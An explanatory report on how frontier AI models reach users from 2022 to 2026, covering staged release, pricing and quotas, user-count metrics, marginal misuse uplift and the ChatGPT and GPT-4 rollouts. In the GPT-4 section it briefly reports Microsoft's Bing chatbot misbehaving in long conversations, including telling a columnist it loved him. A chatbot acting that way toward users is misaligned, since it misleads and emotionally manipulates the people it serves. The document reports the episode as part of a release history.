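# How fast and how widely new frontier AI models reach users, 2022 to 2026

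## How a new model reaches users, and how reach and misuse are measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, and people mostly use them in one of two ways. In a chat product such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, a person types a request and reads the answer. Through an application programming interface, or API, a customer's software sends text to a model on the developer's servers and gets text back. API customers pay by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long.

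A chat product can reach many people without its newest capabilities spreading as far or misuse becoming more capable. Checking whether either has happened in a given case requires knowing how a model gets from its developer to the public, what the usual counts measure, and what a would-be wrongdoer could already do without the model.

### From the training run to the free plan

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, went through nearly every stage of the usual route, so it makes a convenient example.

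When a training run ends, the developer has a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Its own staff are normally the first to use the model. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company ran a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a check on Astra's behaviour, before using the model internally. Staff and outside testers also tried to jailbreak Astra, meaning to find requests that get past its refusals. OpenAI patched what they found and re-ran old attacks against the patched version.

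Developers also test for dangerous abilities, and the results can change the launch. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which abilities require which safeguards. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had this rating, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the launch had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly for this safety work and partly because of a pause after a July security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also submitted the model to the US government for review before release, under a voluntary agreement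 whose terms are not public (Fortune, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell what would have counted as failing. Because of delays like these, a launch date is a late and rather imprecise indication of when a capability first existed.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in a programme called Daybreak Access, with paid ChatGPT plans and API developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most paying subscribers therefore could not use the model at launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company reset customers' usage limits as compensation, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro plans began to get Astra a day after launch, according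 to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Cloud resellers, which rent out computing and offer other firms' models alongside it, come next. Amazon Web Services put Astra on its Bedrock service on 8 September, five days after launch (AWS, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Businesses could then call the model under the access and audit controls they already used for their other software.

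Free users wait longest, and what they get is a different model. OpenAI's log of changes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, has "GPT-6" arriving in ordinary chat on 7 October for paid plans and a day later for Free and for Go, a cheap plan. But the paid plans got a model called GPT-6 Sol, and Free and Go got one called GPT-6 Luna. Astra stayed in the "Pro" reasoning option and in Codex, the company's coding tool. Five weeks after launch, then, a free user could truthfully claim to be using GPT-6 without ever having touched the model that made the news in September. (Even the company's own pages disagree on the details: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna in early December.)

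*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts release methods into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted by the developer, open through a cloud service or API, downloadable, and fully open. Astra went from closed to API access in under a week and has not been released for download. A developer can monitor API customers for misuse and cut off their access, but can't do either with someone running a downloaded copy.

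### How price, limits and defaults ration a model

At each step, the developer decides who can use the model and how much of it they get.

Providers limit API customers' use mainly through price and quotas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for developers, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A request with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out therefore costs 3.5 cents, which hardly anyone would notice. A software agent that reads two million tokens over many requests and writes 100,000 costs $25 before any discount for repeated text, so a company running thousands of such jobs a day will seriously consider a cheaper model. Quotas allow the lowest listed customer tier 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute, and the highest tier 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens. Customers move up automatically as they use and spend more.

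Chat subscribers pay a flat fee, so OpenAI limits their use by counting messages. In June 2026, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages to GPT-5.5 every three hours, after which OpenAI switched their chats to a "mini" version until the limit reset. That is nearly one message a minute, so only heavy users reached the cap, but their subscriptions did not guarantee that GPT-5.5 would answer every message. GPT-5.4 mini, released in March, was likewise the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also gave it to free users who picked the "Thinking" option.

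The least noticeable way for a developer to influence which model people use is to set the default, the model that answers when a user has chosen nothing. In August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna the default for free users and gave them unlimited text chats, while Plus and Pro users had the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send* reports that Luna was the smallest model in its family. The two changes for free users are connected, because a developer can afford to give away unlimited use of a small model. Free users could press a "Think" button for harder questions, but the default applied to everyone who didn't. OpenAI has since built the split into its product names. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and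 Sol as the one for everyday work.

### Availability, reach and diffusion

Availability, reach and diffusion are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Availability is who may use a model on a given date, which depends on country, price plan and vetting. Reach is the number of people or organisations that use it in a given period, however lightly. Diffusion is the spread of a capability into regular use that changes what people and organisations do. Availability can change overnight. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, for Pro subscribers in the United States but not for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Diffusion is much slower, and a launch announcement cannot show that it has happened.

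People who are allowed to use a model and want to may still be unable to. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a model or its parts available, from access, which covers everything a person needs in order to use them. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, skill, eligibility) and utility (whether the model works in the user's language, takes images, accepts long documents). Its clearest example is Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta lets anyone download. Running it at reduced numerical precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, excluding the server. GPT-4's weights are not available for outsiders to download, but the model was far easier for an ordinary person to use because OpenAI paid for hosting and supplied a chat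 window. The paper also notes that a good interface helps malicious users with few computer skills as much as it helps anyone else.

Companies and researchers measure reach with a few standard counts, and each can mislead.

Weekly active users are the accounts or people counted as using a product at least once in seven days. For ChatGPT, use means sending a message. In the Japanese version of its August post, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had a billion users a week. Someone who asked for one recipe counts the same as a programmer who worked with the model for forty hours.

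Monthly active users are the same measure taken over a month, and comparing them with weekly figures can mislead. Suppose 100 people each open a product in just one week of the month, 25 in each week. The product has 100 monthly users and 25 weekly ones. If the same 100 people came back every week, both figures would be 100. A company that compares its monthly figure with a rival's weekly one can look up to four times as large as it would on a weekly count.

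Message counts only partly measure how heavily people use a model, because a "thanks" counts the same as an instruction that sets an agent to work for three hours. As agents take over longer tasks, the count can stay flat while the amount of work grows.

Token counts measure the text a model processes, including text no person reads. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and chat software commonly re-sends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn of a ten-turn conversation adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and 10,000 on the last, a total of 55,000 for a conversation 10,000 tokens long. A rise in token traffic may therefore come from longer chats or wordier models, without any new users.

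None of these totals alone shows which model answered, and that is the biggest gap for questions about dangerous capabilities.

### Uplift over what people already have

People use models to do many harmful things they could have done anyway. Misuse uplift is how much a model increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. For a single attempt, it is the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it.

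The standard statement of this idea comes from a debate about models with downloadable weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of such models as the risk they add to what society already faces from closed models or from older technology such as web search. A language model that recites facts about a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same facts are on the web. Under this framework, an analyst making a complete case must name the threat and the people behind it, describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, give evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged seven published misuse studies by this standard and found six incomplete, though they add that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

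Kapoor and colleagues reached very different conclusions about two of their own cases. They judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated search for software vulnerabilities, because attackers have long had "fuzzers", which throw malformed input at a program until something breaks, and defenders can run the same tools on their own code. They found considerable marginal risk and few good defences for sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People could make such images in Photoshop decades ago, but it took skill. An image model tuned to a particular person's face lets a novice do it on a laptop, and the victims are already numerous.

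The conclusion about vulnerabilities applies to models from early 2024. Two and a half years later, OpenAI rated Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws largely by itself, and a fuzzer is no longer a very useful baseline. Marginal-risk estimates can therefore become outdated as models or baselines change.

The choice of baseline can also hide growing risk. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over its predecessor, each release looks nearly harmless compared with the last, but ten releases raise that chance by ten points. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the web without any chatbot, captures the total increase but doesn't isolate the latest release's contribution. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their framework. It provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, and it covers only threats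 that somebody has already identified.

### Why a delay can be worth having

Suppose a new model does offer real uplift. How much damage follows depends partly on whether anyone has had time to get ready.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe harm as the result of a chain of events. A developer creates a capability, it becomes available to various users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. (They call the availability step "diffusion", using the word more loosely than we do above.) Developers can intervene early in the chain by withholding or restricting a capability. Adaptation is everything society does later in the chain, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. In their example, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick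 particular employees. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train employees to spot the emails, limit how many of them can open sensitive files, and plant false documents so that a thief gets less from a break-in. These measures take months or years, so the paper recommends staged release, in which a developer opens a model to successive groups of users, giving others time to adapt before everyone has it.

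*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how long that time lasts. In its model, the same money buys more computing operations each year, and the same number of operations produces a better model. One result is an access effect, in which training a model to a fixed standard becomes cheaper, so more people can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other is a performance effect, in which the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer discovering a dangerous capability and that capability reaching malicious actors. Governments and companies can use this period to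 prepare defences. The leaders' own stronger models may help, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

An API greatly shortens the wait for a capability, as Pilz and colleagues acknowledge, because customers can use the capability without being able to train a model that has it. Astra reached a cloud reseller five days after it reached its first outside organisations. But when access is through an API, the developer can still control use by filtering requests and closing accounts. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control, and so, in effect, does a rival training an equally capable model without safeguards. So there are two periods to watch, a short one before many people can use a capability under supervision and a longer one before they can use it without supervision.

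The case for delay has weaknesses. Delay helps only if someone uses the extra time, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on what they knew about smoking. Restrictions also limit good uses, because a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease. In some fields, especially biotechnology, attack may be so much easier than defence that no realistic head start would be enough for defenders. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers do not always recognise a dangerous capability before release. When they miss one, defenders learn some of what they need to know only after the public has the model. This is a reason to prefer a limited release to either a full release or none, provided someone monitors early users closely.

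### Expected harm, worked twice

These pieces fit into one product. The expected added harm from a model over a year, $H$, is

$$H = N \times m \times i \times s \times u \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of users, $m$ the share who have the model in question, $i$ the share of those who intend a given harm, $s$ the chance that safeguards fail to stop them, $u$ the uplift in their chance of success, and $D$ the damage from one success. The user count in a headline is $N$ alone. Staged release holds down $m$, and vetting holds down $i$ among those with access. Better defences reduce the chance that an attack works at all, and usually $u$ with it, while good recovery plans reduce $D$.

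Every number in the following table is invented. Each person with harmful intent makes one attempt a year.

| | Petty online fraud | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Users ($N$) | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share with the model ($m$) | 90% (the free default is enough) | 1% (only the frontier model helps) |
| Share intending the harm ($i$) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance safeguards fail ($s$) | 50% | 5% |
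| Uplift in success ($u$) | 2 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Damage per success ($D$) | $200 | $10 billion |
| Expected added harm ($H$) | $1.8 million | $50 million |

In the fraud column, 900,000 people try and each adds $2 of expected harm, while in the attack column ten people each add $5 million.

The formula is a product, so doubling any factor doubles the result in either column. But if the company signs up another 500 million free users, all on the default model, only the fraud column changes. Fraud rises from $1.8 million to $2.8 million, in proportion to the number of people who have that model. The expected harm from attacks stays the same because nobody new has the frontier model, so $N$ rises and $m$ falls by the same factor.

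Suppose the number of users stays the same, but one of the ten would-be attackers is a skilled group that gets past the safeguards half the time and gains ten percentage points from the model. That single account contributes $500 million, ten times the previous total for all ten, and closing it would do more good than closing every fraudster's account on the service. Multiplying averages hides the effect of such an account, so for rare harms it is safer to calculate $s \times u \times D$ for each person and add the results.

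If the company gave the frontier model itself to 90% of users, however, the formula would produce 900 would-be attackers instead of ten, and $4.5 billion instead of $50 million. That assumes the new users are as likely to be dangerous as those who had already paid, which is doubtful, since a subscription of $100 or $200 a month is a trivial expense for anyone planning an attack on that scale. The true increase would be far smaller if price had kept out only half-hearted attackers, but it could be larger if vetting had kept out determined ones.

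A few years without a successful attack would not settle the question either. The attack column implies 0.005 extra successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. Even if the risk were ten times higher, a decade would most likely pass without an extra attack.

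## 2022–2023: ChatGPT opens to everyone, GPT-4 opens in stages

The number of users, $N$ in that formula, first became very large with ChatGPT. OpenAI put the chatbot on a public website on 30 November 2022, free to anyone in a supported country who made an account. By then the company had trained GPT-4, a much stronger model, but it did not open GPT-4 to all its paying developers until July 2023. Free ChatGPT users waited even longer, so the model available to everyone in 2023 was mostly the older one.

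### A chat window on an existing model

OpenAI's launch post (2022) called ChatGPT a free "research preview" that would help the company learn the system's strengths and weaknesses from users. OpenAI built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training in early 2022. Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative answers, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model further. It had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, a family of models that developers could already use through the API.

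Developers got davinci-003, a model closely related to ChatGPT, at almost the same time as ChatGPT's release, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. An earlier GPT-3.5 model had been on the API for months, and people with an OpenAI account could type prompts into it on a web page called the Playground. People at OpenAI saw ChatGPT as a more polished version of two-year-old technology, Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*.

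Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. The Verge (2024) reports that about 10% of an early test group used the chatbot every day. Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes an account of a staff betting pool on how many people would try it in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

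Two versions of nearly the same model came out together, one through an API and one through a chat box, and only the chat box drew millions of people. The comparison is about as close to an experiment on the effect of an interface as the history of these products offers. Time credited the chat version's success to its simple text box, which anyone who had used Google already understood.

It is a messy experiment, though, because ChatGPT was free, while API customers paid by the token once their trial credit ran out. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT specifically for dialogue, so its ability to take follow-up questions and admit mistakes was partly a difference in capability, as well as in presentation. And a chat interface was not enough to make a weak product succeed. Meta had released a chatbot called BlenderBot a few months earlier, and it flopped, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an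 AI arms race*, a New York Times column reprinted in Khaleej Times. Galactica, another Meta language model, was public for only three days.

Most likely, GPT-3.5 had been good enough to interest the general public for most of 2022, but OpenAI had not yet put it where most people would find it. If so, ChatGPT's growth in its first weeks shows how many people a capability could reach once it became easy and free to try. It does not indicate that the capability had suddenly improved.

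### What the 100 million counted

The best-known figure for this period is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published this estimate in a note on 1 February 2023, using data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic. They estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January and about 13 million unique visitors a day, as Hu (2023) reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. OpenAI had not published a monthly figure.

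The count behind the estimate was higher than 100 million. Urgent Communications' *ChatGPT may be fastest-growing app of all time, UBS Says* gives 123 million unique visitors a month, up 116% on the month before. Dividing 123 million by 2.16 gives 57 million, the same number of December "users" that ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) takes from UBS. So the December figure, and presumably the January one, counts Similarweb's unique visitors.

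A unique visitor is roughly a device. Similarweb gives an ID to each device in a network that shares browsing data with it, then estimates a site's whole audience from that sample. It adds desktop and mobile visitors together without removing people who appear in both (Similarweb, *Unique Visitors*). That help page is recent, but Similarweb already described the metric as a count of devices in 2020, when it announced a separate count of people (Similarweb, *Understand Absolute Reach with Deduplicated Traffic Data*).

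How much could this matter? If a share $f$ of people used ChatGPT on both a computer and a phone, 123 million devices correspond to

$$\frac{123}{1+f} \text{ million people.}$$

If $f$ is 23%, the estimate is 100 million, and if $f$ is 50%, it is 82 million. Shared computers in schools and homes have the opposite effect, since a family of four using one laptop is counted once. The count can also include visitors who never sent a message. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts people as active users only if they sent one, and in January 2023 many visitors were met with a notice that the service was full.

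The column in Khaleej Times gives rival figures from two people with knowledge of OpenAI's data, who put ChatGPT at more than 30 million users and roughly 5 million visits a day two months after launch. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered this much more reliable than an estimate built on a sample of browsers. He has a point, but the insiders' figures are hard to reconcile with Similarweb's. Carr, in *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, a post on Similarweb's own site, puts traffic in the last week of January at about 25 million visits a day, five times the insiders' number. Double-counted devices can't explain the gap, because a visit is one visit whichever device somebody uses. A slightly outdated figure can't explain it either, because Carr estimated that traffic was growing by 3.4% a day, and a fivefold rise at that rate takes 48 days. Either Similarweb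 overestimated or the insiders meant something narrower by "visit". The insiders did not define "user" either, so the 30 million could be people active that month or everyone who had ever signed up.

Traffic to all of openai.com rose from 18 million visits in November 2022 to 304 million in December and 667 million in January, according to Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits*. Most of this evidence relies on Similarweb, as the UBS estimate does, so it adds little independent support for that estimate. It seems safe to say that ChatGPT had tens of millions of users in January 2023, and 100 million is possible.

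On 6 November 2023, Sam Altman told OpenAI's first developer conference that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users. UBS's 100 million for January was a monthly figure, so the two are not directly comparable. January's weekly audience must have been between the daily average of 13 million and the monthly total of 123 million. By November, it could have changed by anything from a fall of a fifth to a nearly eightfold rise. If the insiders' 30 million was the true monthly total for January, the weekly audience had more than tripled.

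Growth was not steady in between. Fortune (2023) reported Similarweb's estimate that visits to ChatGPT's website fell 9.7% in June and unique visitors fell 5.7%. Fortune raised the possibility that people were tiring of chatbots. School holidays would also have reduced traffic, as would the iPhone app OpenAI had released in May, since website data leaves out people who moved to the app.

### Whether it was a record

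The UBS analysts wrote only that in 20 years they could not "recall a faster ramp in a consumer internet app", but by July Fortune was calling ChatGPT the fastest-growing app in history.

Korzekwa (2023), in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, checked the claim for the research group AI Impacts and found that the phone game Pokémon GO was faster. It reached 100 million downloads in 27 days, while ChatGPT took 61 days to reach 100 million users. He spent only a day or two on the data and interpolated some of it, but the gap is wide enough that even sizable errors wouldn't close it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, because downloads aren't the same as users and Pokémon GO had months of publicity before its release. Korzekwa found no news articles about ChatGPT from before its launch.

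The other familiar comparisons have similar trouble.

| Product | Time to 100 million | Unit | Who could join at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon GO | 27 days | Downloads | Phone owners in a few countries |
| ChatGPT | 61 days | Estimated website visitors | Anyone in a supported country |
| TikTok | About 9 months | Users, from app data | App users outside China |
| Instagram | 854 days | Users or registrations announced by the company | iPhone owners |
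| Facebook | 1,608 days | "Active users" announced by the company | Harvard students |

Facebook's entry is the most misleading. It counts from February 2004, when only people at Harvard could join, but Facebook did not admit the general public until 26 September 2006. It reached 100 million users about 21 months after that, less than half the usual figure. Facebook already had several million student users when it opened to the public, so counting from the later date makes its growth look a little more impressive than it was. Instagram was available only on iPhones for its first 18 months, and a million people joined within a day of its Android release.

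Whether ChatGPT grew faster than TikTok depends on which count of ChatGPT's users one accepts. UBS's estimate put ChatGPT well ahead. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* instead used OpenAI's weekly counts and compared the products by months since launch. In that comparison, TikTok stayed ahead for about two and a half years. The method favours TikTok, whose figures are monthly and include people who came over from Musical.ly, an app it absorbed in 2018. Even so, the result differs greatly from the claim that ChatGPT gained as many users in two months as TikTok did in nine.

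Meta's Threads soon broke any record ChatGPT held. People could join it with an existing Instagram account, and it had 100 million registrations five days after its launch in July 2023, according to the claim-checking site Lenz. This is weak evidence that Threads changed more lives than Facebook, because sign-up speed depends heavily on how many people are already online and how easy a product is to try. Both had become more favourable to new products since Facebook launched in 2004.

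### GPT-4 takes eleven months

OpenAI released GPT-4 much more slowly than ChatGPT. According to GPT-4's system card, the safety document published with the model, the company had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early August 2022. OpenAI later wrote that it spent more than six months on safety work between the end of training and release, and more than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's staff therefore already had a more advanced model throughout ChatGPT's first winter.

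Most of the first members of the public to use GPT-4 didn't know they were using it. On 7 February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, opened a preview of a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, to people on a waiting list. Microsoft described the model only as a new one from OpenAI, more powerful than ChatGPT. Within ten days, it limited users to five exchanges per session because the chatbot had behaved strangely in long conversations, including telling a New York Times columnist that it loved him. On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that the preview had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks.

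That was the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 under its own name. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20 plan, got it with a cap on messages, which OpenAI soon tightened to 25 every three hours. Developers could join a waiting list for the API. A few companies, such as Duolingo, had been building on the model beforehand. Through the API, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while the model behind free ChatGPT cost $2 per million for both. Even developers who got access early therefore had a strong reason to keep most traffic on the old model.

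Microsoft dropped Bing's waiting list on 4 May. On 6 July, 114 days after the model's launch, OpenAI opened the GPT-4 API to every existing developer with a record of payment and promised access to new developers by the end of the month. This was faster than the opening of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which had a waiting list for 17 months.

GPT-4 took about eleven months, from the start of August 2022 to July 2023, to go from OpenAI's staff to any developer willing to pay. A hundred million people a week were using ChatGPT, but free users stayed on GPT-3.5 throughout 2023 and did not get a flagship model until 2024. As *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) notes, GPT-4 was available for free through Microsoft's Bing Chat. Whether ordinary people used GPT-4 therefore depended more on which chatbot they habitually opened than on whether they could pay.

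From March 2023, anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-4 could get access for $20, and from May they could use it with a Microsoft account. The later stages widened casual use and let developers build products, but they did not keep out anyone determined to do harm. Any protection the schedule offered against misuse came almost entirely from the months before February 2023, when few people outside OpenAI and Microsoft knew there was anything to prepare for.

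Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was more cautious with its first model. The company wrote in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research. It began deployment only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. After a closed test with partners, businesses could apply for access from 14 March, the day GPT-4 launched. Anthropic opened a chat website on 11 July, in the United States and the United Kingdom only. Claude took about as long to go from training to its first ordinary business customers as GPT-4 took to go from training to open API access, and at that point it had a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users.

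### Where ChatGPT was closed

In early 2023, OpenAI did not accept ChatGPT sign-ups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran, parts of Africa and some other places. It also excluded Ukraine until February. Some of these exclusions followed from American sanctions. China itself also restricted access to foreign websites and, from August 2023, placed public chatbots under the oversight of its regulators.

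OpenAI judged location from a user's internet address and phone number, so people in China got around these restrictions by renting foreign numbers and connecting through virtual private networks (VPNs), which make traffic appear to come from elsewhere. Official country figures omit such users or count them in the wrong country.

Italy is the only place where many people had ChatGPT, lost it and got it back. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors and refunded subscribers. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, fuller privacy notices and a form people could use to object to training on their data.

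In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban to measure how much people depended on ChatGPT. They compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, while interest in tools for evading blocks rose. A two-day effect is weak evidence for any claim about productivity, but it does suggest that some programmers had worked ChatGPT into their daily routine within four months of its launch and needed only a couple of days to find a way around the ban.

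### Learning by release, or racing

OpenAI had a reason for releasing models before it fully understood them. Its launch post described ChatGPT as the latest step in "iterative deployment", in which lessons from each release shape the safeguards on the next. In December 2022 Brockman wrote, "We believe in shipping early & often", in a post quoted in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT*. Altman's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond* gives the fullest version of the argument. It argues that laboratory testing cannot predict what millions of people will try, and that if stronger models are coming anyway, it is better for the public, schools and lawmakers to meet them in modest steps than to face a far more powerful system all at once.

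ChatGPT fits the argument well in one respect. Developers could already use similar models through an API, so its release added little to what a skilled wrongdoer could do, but it let a very large number of people learn what such models were like. OpenAI could also change or withdraw the service at any time.

The timing fits less well with a plan to learn from public use. OpenAI's staff had about two weeks' notice, and according to the column in Khaleej Times, executives ordered the launch because they feared that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was ready. They also hoped for feedback. In the account that Willison quotes, some employees in safety roles did not know the launch had happened. They would probably have known if the main purpose had been to study how the public used the model. OODA Loop summarises an interview in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer,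 recalled an executive meeting devoted to whether to release ChatGPT, at which Altman favoured "just trying it".

Other companies then sped up. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had held back its chatbot Sparrow on safety grounds, and Google was testing another, LaMDA, with limited groups, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Two months after ChatGPT's launch, Google was cutting its own red tape to release products, Bove (2023) reported in *The A.I. revolution is here*. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, contrasted this "frantic corner-cutting" with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back.

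OpenAI was aware of this danger. For the GPT-4 system card, it asked expert forecasters how different launch plans would affect the pace of competition, and they predicted that delaying a further six months would slow it. OpenAI launched GPT-4 without that delay. It could argue that a delay by one developer achieves little once others are close behind. Sparrow gives this argument some support, because DeepMind's decision to hold it back did not keep chatbots from the public for long.

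A limited trial seems to have been enough to expose at least one large fault. Microsoft's Bing chatbot misbehaved while people were still on a waiting list for it, and Microsoft had limits in place before the general public arrived. Italy's objections to ChatGPT concerned privacy notices and age checks, which a lawyer could have raised before anyone used it. But a limited trial could not have shown how schools would cope. Many banned ChatGPT within weeks and then had to work out what to do about homework. New York City's schools lifted their ban in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, so schools were still learning from one model when the next one arrived.

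GPT-4's staged release looks more like a learning process, but a shortage of computing power would have produced much the same order, because a company short of chips would also start with paying customers, cap their messages and put developers on a waitlist. OpenAI warned at launch that it expected to be severely short of capacity. When it opened the API in July, it made further increases in developers' limits depend on the computing power it had available.

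## 2024–2025: Flagship models become free, and most users stay on the default

OpenAI's free users did not get a flagship model until GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4. It matched GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, on English text and code, and cost half as much through the API. OpenAI said two years of efficiency work had allowed it to offer a model of that standard so widely (*Hello GPT‑4o*, 2024).

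Over the next eighteen months, access depended largely on how much a model cost to run. Some new models reached free and paying users on the same day, while others never reached the free plan. Most people who could have chosen a stronger model in ChatGPT stayed on the default.

### Five launches

The table compares four OpenAI launches with one of Google's. By 2025 ChatGPT had a $200 Pro plan above Plus, as well as Team, Enterprise and Edu plans for organisations.

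| Model | Who had it on day one | Limits at launch | API | Wait for free users | Company's user count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Free, Plus and Team, as the rollout reached them | Free: varied with demand. Plus: up to five times as much | Same day, for text and images | None | Over 100 million a week |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Plus and Team | 30 messages a week, soon 50 | Same day, for the top spending tier only | No free access planned, except to the smaller o1-mini | About 200 million a week |
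| GPT-4.5, 27 February 2025 | Pro | Plus, once it had access: 50 messages a week | Same day, for all paying developers | Never free | Over 400 million a week |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as the rollout reached them | Free: 10 messages every five hours. Plus: 80 every three hours | Same day, in three sizes | None, but a few days for full reasoning | About 700 million a week |
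| Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Everyone in the Gemini app | Higher for subscribers | Same day | None | Over 650 million a month, Gemini app |

Free users had limited access to GPT-4o. Once they reached their limit, ChatGPT switched them back to GPT-3.5, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. By May 2025, the fallback had improved to GPT-4.1 mini, a much newer small model.

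GPT-4o cut costs by more than half for API customers working in certain languages, because it split their text into fewer tokens as well as halving the price per token. In OpenAI's example, a short greeting in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, so it cost about a ninth of what it had before. English text needed only about 10% fewer tokens.

Access to o1-preview was far more limited. OpenAI (2024) presented the model, its first reasoning model, as a new level of capability for hard problems. On a qualifying exam for the International Mathematics Olympiad, GPT-4o solved 13% of the problems, while the next version of o1, still in development, solved 83%. Plus subscribers could send o1-preview 30 messages a week, or about four a day. Developers needed to be in API tier 5, which required having spent $1,000 with OpenAI, according to the list of tiers Willison gave a year later in *gpt-5 and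 gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. Even they were limited to 20 requests a minute, which was enough for a prototype but too few for a popular product.

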